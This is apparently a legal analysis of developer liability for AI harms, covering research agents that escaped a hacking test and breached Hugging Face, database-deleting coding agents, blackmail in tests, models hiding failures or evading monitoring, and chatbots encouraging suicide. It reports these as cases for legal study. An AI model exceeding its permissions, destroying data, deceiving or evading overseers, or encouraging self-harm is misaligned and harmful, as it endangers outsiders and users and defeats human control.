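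The post's argument about the hidden flaw works better for breach than for remoteness. Someone who keeps a dangerous animal can foresee its escape without knowing which bolt on the cage will fail. But nobody can repair a flaw before someone finds it, so OpenAI could fairly say on May 1 that it had built a barrier and had no reason to distrust it. Calling an event "unprecedented" also claims less than calling it "unforeseeable", because engineers foresee many kinds of accident before they first happen.

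A court could therefore reasonably find that, as of May 1, this kind of harm was foreseeable but OpenAI had taken reasonable care. To win, Hugging Face would need to identify an easy precaution that OpenAI had not taken. It might point to an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident, which found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Instructions are easy to add, but they might have made the models look less capable than they were, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Nobody had measured the benefit by May 1, either.

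### June 28, after the alert

By June 28, OpenAI had much more warning. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to, and responders had traced suspicious activity on the company's research network to a cybersecurity test. METR had also reported in May that agents facing hard tasks routinely exceeded their permissions.

By OpenAI's own account, agents had reached the internet without permission on May 26, and employees noticed instances of this around that time. The UK Human Rights Blog post nevertheless treats the July escape as the first. If a first escape puts a developer on notice of the next, OpenAI should have foreseen the July escape.

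OpenAI has two decent answers. First, a hacking test is supposed to set off alarms, so responders who see an agent probing a network during one may reasonably assume that the probing is part of the test. Second, the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face has to show that harm to outsiders was foreseeable. In states that follow *Palsgraf*, a judge might even dismiss the claim on that ground.

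The second answer would be convincing if the barrier between the research network and the internet had seemed intact. But the internal team had reason to know it was not, though the on-call staff may never have heard this. A court that treats the company as knowing what its employees learned in their jobs would combine the two observations. Even a court that refused to combine employees' actual knowledge could ask whether a careful developer would have made sure that the people answering alerts knew about earlier escapes.

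Foreseeability alone does not settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the run. Suppose that stopping it for a week would have cost $500,000, that an intrusion would cost outsiders $20 million, and that stopping would have prevented it. By Learned Hand's formula, OpenAI should have stopped if it ought to have put the chance of an intrusion above

$500,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 2.5%.

Someone who knew only about the alert might reasonably have guessed less than that, but would have found so low a figure harder to defend after learning that agents had already reached the internet. The on-call staff's advice may therefore have been sensible given what they knew, and the company careless in not telling them more. Hugging Face could still win, because a company cannot excuse poor communication among its employees by showing that each of them behaved sensibly.

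### July 7, after the compromise

Hugging Face's case is strongest on July 7, when OpenAI resumed testing. Two days earlier, responders had found an unauthorized user account, among other changes, and had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a service the whole research environment depended on. OpenAI could no longer assume that its agents broke into systems only inside the exercise.

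OpenAI responded by taking the service offline, removing the access that the agents had abused, blocking the routes it knew about, and telling the service's manufacturer about the flaw. OpenAI could argue that a reasonable developer fixes the problem and resumes work. The agents later got out again, partly through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

The argument that the misbehavior was too novel to foresee is weakest here. The agents had just found one previously unknown flaw in this service, and the fixes closed particular routes without changing what made the agents search for them. A reasonable developer would therefore have expected them to look for another flaw.

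OpenAI later found part of the explanation in the test itself. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI could have left them out while it investigated. It had some reason to keep them, because a task no model has solved is useful for detecting a more capable model, and it did this analysis only after the incident. But the agent that tried to get around the internet block on May 8 had also been given a task it could not finish, so a careful investigation in early July might have found the connection.

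The failure of the leaders in charge to see the significance of the notes is also no defense to ordinary negligence, because the standard is objective. On June 27 responders had already linked the suspicious activity to agents leaving notes, so the company had the information eight days before its leaders needed it. The leaders' ignorance would be more useful against a claim for punitive damages, which in California depends on the involvement of senior people.

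On the invented figures above, OpenAI should have kept the tests paused unless it could reasonably estimate the remaining risk to outsiders at below 2.5%. Such a low estimate would be bold so soon after agents had taken over an internal service, though evidence that engineers had thoroughly tested the repaired barrier might justify it. The report describes the repairs but doesn't mention any such testing.

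Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the intrusion. If the careless act was restarting the tests, that would be easy, because agents taking those tests carried out the intrusion. If it was poor monitoring, Hugging Face could point to OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI would object that it improved the system after learning exactly what to look for. The statement shows that better monitoring could have prevented the intrusion, but not that a reasonable developer would have had that monitoring in July.

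### Financial losses that negligence law leaves out

A claimant who proves all this may still recover little, because negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss, even when it was foreseeable. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

The usual English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972). Workmen carelessly cut a cable and left a factory without power for over fourteen hours. The metal in the furnace was damaged, and the Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damage and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. The court refused another £1,767 for four batches that the factory could have melted if the power had stayed on. Anyone who cuts a factory's power can foresee that it will lose production, so foreseeability doesn't explain why the court treated the losses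 differently. Lord Denning feared that if claims like the one for the four batches were allowed, there would be no end of them.

California's supreme court took a similar view in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak at a storage facility had driven thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. The court accepted that the businesses' purely economic losses were foreseeable, but it refused to make the gas company pay for them, partly because it found no workable way to decide which businesses should be compensated.

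Hackers mostly cause pure economic loss. Suppose an intrusion corrupts data worth $200,000, the victim spends $2 million on investigators, and its customers lose $30 million from a day without its service. If the court treats data as property, the victim should recover the $200,000. It might also recover the cost of the investigation if that was needed to repair the damage, but if the agents only read and copied files, a court could call the entire bill pure economic loss. The customers would probably recover nothing from the developer in a negligence claim. Courts make exceptions where the defendant took on responsibility toward the claimant or had a special relationship with it, but breaking into a stranger's servers is unlikely to create either.

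Hugging Face may not be a complete stranger to OpenAI, because OpenAI was its customer. Contract law does compensate financial loss, so Hugging Face might do better to argue that the agents broke its terms of service, if those terms cover what happened. The UK Human Rights Blog post suggests a claim for trespass to goods, which protects possessions from interference. In 2026, an English court applied that tort to hacking when it held Saudi Arabia liable for putting spyware on a critic's phones. But Saudi Arabia acted deliberately, and no English case has yet dealt with an unintended intrusion into a database.

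### A model that was never for sale

Product liability does not require the victim to prove carelessness, which could avoid some of these problems. But it applies only to products that somebody has supplied, and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a producer a defense if it never supplied the product to anyone. According to the UK Human Rights Blog post, the act also benefits only consumers, and its definition of a product does not include software. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, but only if a company places it on the market or puts it into service after December 9, 2026. A claimant might argue that a developer puts a model into service by running it on its own computers in the EU. That argument would stretch a law written mainly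 for products that reach users, and it would not cover tests in California. The directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not use it in any case. American product liability likewise applies to companies that sell or distribute a product.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part. It reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data to a public page. But OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards than customers get, so a court might well decide that the product on sale was not the one that caused the harm.

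Even where product liability applies, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective. The post calls the regime a "qualified" form of strict liability because proving a defect brings back some of the questions courts ask in negligence cases.

Negligence has the advantage of covering conduct, whether or not anything is for sale. A chemical company that blows up its neighbors' houses while testing an experimental fuel cannot avoid a negligence claim because it never sold the fuel. As developers give unreleased models more work and more access, people harmed by those models will have to rely on negligence more often, and their claims will be subject to its rule against recovery for pure economic loss.

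### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI or announced a settlement. On the day OpenAI admitted its part, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That remark would not prevent a negligence claim, because negligence does not require malice. He later asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defenses, ITPro reported.

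On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It asked a California court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit relies on the state's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer "knowingly and without permission" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

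The word "knowingly" makes this claim harder to prove than negligence. Showing that OpenAI should have known what its agents were doing may not be enough, and OpenAI says it did not link them to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it happened. That may be why the nonprofit alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control. The suit also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute still allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, so OpenAI could argue that nobody could have expected what the agents did.

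California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, not negligence. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*), none of which would compensate Hugging Face.

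The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If people at OpenAI knew about many of these cases before July 7, the cases would greatly strengthen the argument that OpenAI should have foreseen the intrusion. Cases that OpenAI found only by searching its records afterward would add much less. The state may need a court's help to find out when OpenAI learned of them, because it says OpenAI answered an earlier subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Alabama's attorney general has also issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

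Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California seems to be singling the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could hurt OpenAI's defense in a negligence case. If the labs had identified the challenge before July, a reasonable lab would have foreseen it.

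## Published incidents and research as knowledge of the whole field

Developers can learn a lot about frontier models from other companies' accidents and other laboratories' papers. A developer that ignored them may still have constructive knowledge of the dangers these revealed. It is harder to say which publications a reasonable developer would follow, and whether a single one is enough to establish that knowledge.

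### The knowledge of an expert

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They have to keep up with scientific discoveries about their products and test for dangers that science could reveal.

Choi's view is that a reasonable modeler need not adopt cutting-edge research, but Choi was writing about techniques. A developer that reads about a new way to detect deception may reasonably wait to see whether it works. It has less reason to wait when a paper reports that models like its own deceive people, because checking its own model may take only a few more tests.

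The California Supreme Court, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), set out the usual test for which risks a manufacturer must warn about. Carl Anderson had worked as an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near people who installed and removed asbestos insulation, and said the asbestos had damaged his lungs. At trial he relied on strict product liability rather than negligence. The manufacturers wanted to present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the asbestos. The court held that such evidence was allowed, since a company cannot warn of something unknowable. A manufacturer must warn only of risks that were "known or knowable" in light of the best scientific knowledge generally recognized at the time.

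The court also considered a manufacturer whose own tests contradict everyone else's. Such a manufacturer might not be negligent if it reasonably trusts its tests and gives no warning, but it is still strictly liable for failing to warn if the scientific community knew of the danger. Suppose five laboratories report that home agents mistake calendar entries for orders, but one developer's trials find no such mistakes. If the court treats the agent as a product, a jury could hold that developer strictly liable for not warning residents, even if it finds that the developer was not negligent. Justice Mosk doubted that the distinction would often matter, because under either theory the claimant must show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the risk.

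The words "generally recognized" matter when only one paper has reported a danger. In February 2025, emergent misalignment was one team's result, and a developer could have denied that the field recognized it. That became much harder after other groups reproduced the effect. But negligence can require a developer to act before the field agrees. If a credible paper reports a serious danger and a developer can check its own model for $2,000, a reasonable developer would probably run the check without waiting for a replication.

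### Accidents at other companies

American judges admit evidence of earlier accidents only if they were "substantially similar" to the one in dispute, but how similar they must be depends on what the claimant wants to prove. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained that judges relax the requirement when the claimant offers the accidents only to show that the defendant had notice of the danger.

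*Hickerson v. Yamaha Motor Corporation USA* lists four factors for using other accidents as evidence about causation: whether the products are similar, whether the alleged defects are similar, whether the defect caused the other accidents, and whether the claimant can rule out other reasonable explanations for those accidents. For notice, the accidents need only be similar enough to have alerted the defendant to the danger.

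Two accidents from July 2025 show the difference. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company that builds on other companies' models. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. In the second accident, a user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and overwrote the files one after another.

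Suppose the architecture firm whose agent deleted its backups wants to use the Replit and Google accidents against the agent's developer. They would be poor evidence that the firm's agent had the same defect, because Replit's agent disobeyed an order, Google's misread the result of a command, and the firm's was trying to free disk space. They would be much better evidence that the developer had notice of the risk, because they showed anyone selling such agents that agents sometimes destroy data they should have left alone.

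The firm would also have to show that the third developer knew or should have known about the earlier accidents before its own happened. In *Croskey v. BMW of North America, et al*, the trial judge admitted evidence only of similar incidents that happened before the plaintiff's accident and that BMW had notice of. The plaintiff appealed, arguing that other incidents should count as evidence of a design defect. A later accident may well show that a design is dangerous, but it could not have warned anybody before the plaintiff's accident. The Replit accident was widely reported, so a developer selling coding agents in 2026 could hardly claim not to know about it.

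The relaxed test still excludes some accidents. Mondaq's *Alaska federal court excludes evidence of not substantially similar events* describes a suit over a 2013 plane crash that the plaintiffs blamed on a broken engine shaft. The judge excluded evidence of five other accidents and incidents, even on the question of notice, because they were not similar enough. An AI developer would find it harder to argue that another company's incident was too different to count, because developers often cannot say what inside a model made it delete a database, while engineers can usually tell one broken engine part from another. The developer therefore has little basis for assuming that its own model would not do the same, especially if it trained the model in much the same way as its rivals did.

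Some accidents have causes specific to one company. When xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X in July 2025, xAI said that a change to the code around the model had led it to echo extremist posts. A developer whose model does not reply to social media posts learned little about its own product from this incident.

An incident can also give more notice as its details come out. Once OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, every laboratory that ran hacking tests had notice that its own agents might escape. OpenAI's August report added a possible link between the escape and unsolvable tasks. A rival whose agents escaped in the same way that autumn could not call the escape unforeseeable, and would also have to explain why it had kept giving them tasks that might be impossible. The UK Human Rights Blog describes the breach as one of a series of recent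 episodes involving rogue agents, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. A series gives rivals stronger notice than a single event, because they cannot as easily blame it on one company's mistake.

### The European defense

European product liability law addresses the field's knowledge more directly and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which left out products launched on the 9th, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) The directive covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

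Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, most damage to private property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs could therefore claim, but the architecture firm could not.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. An agent turning on a stove in the middle of the night looks like an obvious malfunction. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

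A developer whose product was defective escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than contesting foreseeability in negligence, where the claimant has to show that a reasonable developer would have recognized the risk.

Under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, this knowledge counted only if it existed when the product went into circulation. The new directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. For a model on the developer's own servers, that normally means until the developer retires it.

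Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, researchers publish a serious defect in June, and the defect injures a user in September. Only what people could have discovered by January would have mattered under the old rule, but under the new one the user will argue that the June paper defeats the defense.

The developer could reply that the directive joins the date of release and the period of control with "or", so it may be enough to prove that the defect was undiscoverable in January. The user's reading seems better, although courts have yet to rule on it. The developer's reading would make the words about the period of control useless to injured people, whereas the rest of the directive extends the manufacturer's responsibility over time. Safety is judged as of the end of the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer cannot argue that a defect arose only after release if the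 cause was software, an update, or a missing safety update within its control.

The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" affects its safety. Suppose the home agent learns from months of calendar entries that the resident likes an early breakfast, and begins heating the stove before anyone is awake. The developer cannot avoid liability just by showing that the agent learned this after the sale. It could still use the state-of-knowledge defense, but it would have to prove that nobody could have discovered that an agent able to learn such habits was unsafe.

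National law may remove the defense altogether, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive. The European Union now lets countries keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. Countries may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them and they go no further than necessary. A country that proposes one must wait up to six months while the Commission considers it. A country could use this procedure to exclude the defense for home agents, so a developer that sells across the EU may not have the same defense everywhere.

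### Research that stays inside a company

Two older cases on the 1985 directive help show what counts as knowledge. In the first, the European Commission complained that Britain had worded the defense too generously. The British statute referred to what a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered", which the Commission read as a negligence test. The European Court of Justice, in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the statute. It also explained that a court applying the defense must look at the most advanced knowledge, regardless of what the industry usually does or what the particular producer knew. That knowledge must, however, have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

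The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had argued that even one isolated scientific opinion was enough to make a risk foreseeable. On his view, a single paper could defeat the defense before the field had accepted its findings, so European law would be stricter than the California test. But he would not have blamed a European manufacturer for missing a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal that did not circulate outside the region.

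That example no longer suits AI, because Chinese laboratories train some of the best open models and frontier models can translate a paper in seconds. Mr Justice Burton, an English judge, gave a better example in a 2001 judgment reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. He suggested that unpublished research a company keeps inside its own laboratory might count as inaccessible, though he did not have to decide the point.

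Suppose a developer finds in an internal evaluation that its agents hide failed tasks, and tells nobody. If Burton is right, a rival selling a similar agent can still use the defense unless the same information was available elsewhere. The developer that ran the evaluation should not be able to use it, because Burton also thought that a producer that keeps supplying a product with a known risk does so at its own risk.

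The answer is less clear if the developer shares the evaluation confidentially with three other laboratories. The European test is meant to be objective, which suggests that the same knowledge should count against every producer, but it would be odd to call the evaluation accessible to a small company outside the group that had no means of getting it. The European Court left such difficulties to national courts. Negligence law avoids the problem because it asks what a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have known.

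### A known danger that nobody can locate

Burton's judgment concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. About one bag of blood in a hundred was infected. Doctors knew of the risk, but for much of the period they could not tell which bags were infected. The claimants therefore sued under the product liability statute rather than in negligence. The blood authorities argued that the defense should protect a producer that could not find the defect in a particular bag.

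In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), Mr Justice Burton of the Queen's Bench Division held that once people knew, or should have known, that some bags of blood were infected, it was irrelevant that nobody could identify which ones. The authorities' obligation to supply blood to hospitals was also irrelevant.

Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had held that blood carrying HIV was defective but had allowed the defense. The donor had caught the virus too recently for the test to detect it. European courts may therefore not all follow Burton.

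If a developer knows that its model deceives the user in about one session in a million but cannot tell which sessions, the defense should fail on Burton's reasoning about infected bags of blood. The developer also has a weaker excuse than the blood authorities, because nothing obliges it to supply the model.

The comparison with blood is less exact when the uncertainty is about the whole model. Suppose researchers have shown that a common training method sometimes produces models that sabotage code. A developer uses the method, tests its new model in every way it can, and finds nothing. The model later sabotages the software on a customer's home computer. The developer will argue that the bags of blood came from one supply with a known rate of infection, while each model is a new product with its own defects. The customer will argue that researchers knew some models trained this way would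 sabotage code but could not tell which, just as doctors knew some bags were infected but could not tell which.

The customer has the better argument if the training method and the failure are both well documented, but the developer does if researchers knew only that models sometimes have hidden flaws. If that general knowledge were enough to rule out the defense, no AI developer could ever use it.

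Publicity may also help a developer, because it can change what safety people are entitled to expect. Burton thought people might accept a known risk as part of a product, but the patients did not know that the blood they received might be infected. Most people now know that chatbots invent facts, so someone who misses a train because a chatbot invented the timetable may be unable to show a defect. Few people know that an agent might turn on their stove while they sleep, and fewer would accept that risk.

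English judges in two later cases about hip implants disagreed with Burton's view that courts must decide whether a product was defective without considering whether the producer could have avoided the danger. In negligence, avoidability always matters. A developer that knows of a tendency it cannot locate can foresee the harm, but it is not negligent if it took every reasonable precaution.

### How news of a failure travels

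Several public databases collect reports of AI accidents, mostly from the press. They include the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. A developer can search them in a few minutes for incidents in which an AI deleted files, so a developer that never looked would resemble the manufacturer in *Vacwell* that neglected the scientific literature.

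Database entries are not always accurate. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which means out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. A claimant therefore usually could not use an entry to prove that an agent had deleted somebody's files. The claimant could use it to show that the developer had notice of a danger, because a report can give notice even if some details are wrong. A reasonable developer might ignore an anonymous rumor, but not a detailed report that the company involved had confirmed.

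Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in a test set in a fictional office. Rivals could have thought the problem was limited to Claude until the following month, when Anthropic's wider blackmail tests gave them notice about their own models. California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so rivals no longer depend entirely on voluntary disclosure for such information.

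Three laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if the risk is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
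| The EU's AI Act | Without undue delay; a code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

These reports inform other developers much less than a published account does. California exempts them from its public records law, and EU officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A report helps to prove when the developer that filed it knew about the incident, but it does not give notice to developers that have not seen it. California also requires reports only of grave incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so an agent's deletion of a company's database would normally not qualify.

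From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. If a summary reports that four models deceived their developers to escape monitoring, every developer will have notice that this happens. But without an account of how the models did it, a claimant would find it hard to argue that a developer should have known which safeguard to add.

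Confidential information can also become public through a lawsuit, as it did in the state's suit against OpenAI. When only OpenAI and the state knew how often OpenAI had allegedly lost control of agents in testing, rival laboratories had no notice of it. The attorney general then put the figure in a public complaint, so claimants can cite it against any laboratory whose agents escape afterward. The number alone would help them show that an escape was foreseeable, but the laboratory could not learn from it which barriers had failed.

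## Harm that passes through a user's own act

In the stove example, nobody acted between the agent's mistake and the fire. But most of the lawsuits that families have brought over deaths involve a user who killed himself or attacked other people after long conversations with a chatbot. The developer can answer that the user chose to do it. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act.

### When a person's choice breaks the chain

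An adult's free, deliberate and informed act usually ends the responsibility of a defendant who was careless earlier. It may not if the adult's judgment was impaired, or if the act is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against.

The leading English case on impaired judgment is *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). In 1996 an automated arm at a car factory malfunctioned and struck Thomas Corr, an engineer, severing most of his ear. He developed severe depression and killed himself almost six years later. His employer accepted responsibility for the injury and depression but not the death. The House of Lords made it compensate his widow for the death as well. Lord Bingham reasoned that a voluntary, informed decision by an adult of sound mind would have broken the chain of causation, but that Corr had acted under an illness the employer had caused. He also rejected the employer's argument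 that the suicide was unforeseeable, because depression was foreseeable and suicide is not so unusual a result of severe depression that the law should treat it separately.

In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a man who seemed to be of sound mind killed himself in a police cell. The police knew that he might try, and they carelessly gave him the opportunity. They argued that they were not liable because he had made a free choice. The House of Lords held them liable because their duty was to prevent that choice, but it halved the damages because he shared the responsibility.

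American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, except when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental illness that led to the death. Section 34 of the Third Restatement replaces the special rules about intervening acts with the scope-of-risk test of section 29. Under that test, the defendant is liable if harm from such an act was among the risks that made its own conduct careless. The California Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable because reckless driving by listeners was the obvious danger of the contest.

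Because a chatbot developer does not hold its users in custody, the family of a user who died by suicide will usually want to show that the chatbot worsened the user's state of mind, as the factory accident did to the worker's in *Corr*, or urged the user on, as the radio station did its listeners in *Weirum*.

### Encouragement and information

The lawsuits tend to combine two complaints. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that it gave people information about how to harm themselves. Encouraging suicide is misbehavior by the model, but giving information may be what the developer built it to do.

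Ramakrishnan separates the two with a pair of invented conversations. In one, a chatbot begins urging a user to kill himself, or agrees with his delusion that his death will foil a global conspiracy. In the other, a lawyer truthfully tells the chatbot that he is researching AI liability, and they discuss how a model might respond to a depressed person. The chatbot mentions some ordinary facts, which the lawyer later uses to end his life. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the first user's family should recover without proving fault, but cannot believe that any court would hold the developer strictly liable for the lawyer's death.

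A developer with hundreds of millions of users knows that some are suicidal, and in that sense it can foresee both deaths. But it has much less reason to suspect the lawyer, and a precaution strict enough to protect him would affect many other people. Suppose that 10 million people a month ask a chatbot about the side effects of a common medicine, and that one in 100,000 means to misuse the answer. Refusing to answer would thwart about 100 people, but it would turn away 99,999 others for each of them. If a user has just said that he wants to die, the chance of misuse might be one in ten, and a guarded answer would inconvenience only nine others for each person who would misuse it. No user benefits when a chatbot urges suicide, so preventing that would not deprive other users of anything useful.

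The same information can therefore be harmless in one conversation and a foreseeable danger in another. Ramakrishnan accepts this, and would not rule out liability for providing information alone if a developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have caught strong signs of distress. He suggests, however, that courts might set a high bar before such a claim reaches a jury.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about crime. A model might teach a beginner to program so well that the beginner can break into a digital wallet and steal from it. He quotes a Restatement comment that says a roadside display may distract drivers and some buyers of cars or guns will misuse them. The comment calls such misuse "somewhat foreseeable" but says judges should consider public policy before sending these claims to juries. Foreseeability is therefore necessary for liability in these cases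 but may not be sufficient. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should bear no liability for misuse, but he leaves open how much they should bear.

Encouragement can also lead to violence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Guards stopped him before he reached her. According to Krook, the judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he made the attempt. Since then, developers have had public notice that a chatbot can agree with a user's violent plan and that the user may act on it.

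### What the Garcia ruling decided

The best-known ruling concerns Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it at 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. In his last messages, in February 2024, he asked the character what it would say if he could come home right away. It answered, "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later. The company could argue that the character was only inviting him home, as a character in a love story might. Garcia could reply that, after months of such conversations, a carefully designed chatbot would have recognized what he meant.

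In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge found that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care, because the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge also treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That distinction may be hard to apply when the alleged defect is what the chatbot said.

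The judge also considered what Google knew. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model. Garcia alleges that Google refused to release LaMDA for safety reasons, and that its employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. Her claim that Google aided the founders' company required actual knowledge. The judge held that Google's internal research, if Garcia's account of it was true, could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The same research would be stronger evidence in a negligence claim, where it is enough that Google should have known.

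The judge had to accept Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so her ruling was not a finding that the app had caused the boy's death. No jury will decide that question in this case, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related suits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this ruling may give plaintiffs "false hope". The decision is still useful to later claimants because it rejected the argument that a chatbot developer owes its users no duty.

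### The coordinated California cases

Most of the suits against OpenAI over suicides and delusions are in California's state courts. On February 3, 2026, the Superior Court brought *Raine* and similar suits before one judge in San Francisco (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy counts 12 of them (*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), while Daily Journal counts 13 (*OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, three more were expected to join after being filed in October.

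Coordination lets the parties share evidence and argue common legal questions once, but it does not decide who is right. As of early December 2026, no ruling in these cases appears to have settled whether the harm was foreseeable or whether the users' own acts broke the chain of causation. In four of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination, the plaintiffs rely partly on OpenAI's alleged violation of a statute. This could help them prove breach, but they would still have to prove causation.

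A separate federal suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. In April a judge refused to pause it while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling was also procedural. The mother's death raises the harder question about intervening acts, because she was not a user and her son killed her. On Ramakrishnan's view, a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting against him has plainly malfunctioned. If a court agreed, the killing would fall within the danger that made the malfunction serious.

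### Vulnerable users

In *Raine*, OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its position that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to OpenAI, he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

His history could defeat the claim on factual cause. If a jury finds that he would probably have died even if the design had been careful, his parents lose, and the eggshell-skull rule does not change that. But if it finds that careless design caused the death of a boy who had long been at risk, the rule prevents OpenAI from arguing that a less vulnerable boy would have survived. His history might then affect only the damages, as the pre-malignant tissue did in *Smith v Leech Brain*.

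The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions. They also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger, so OpenAI would have trouble claiming that it had no way to tell this user was at risk.

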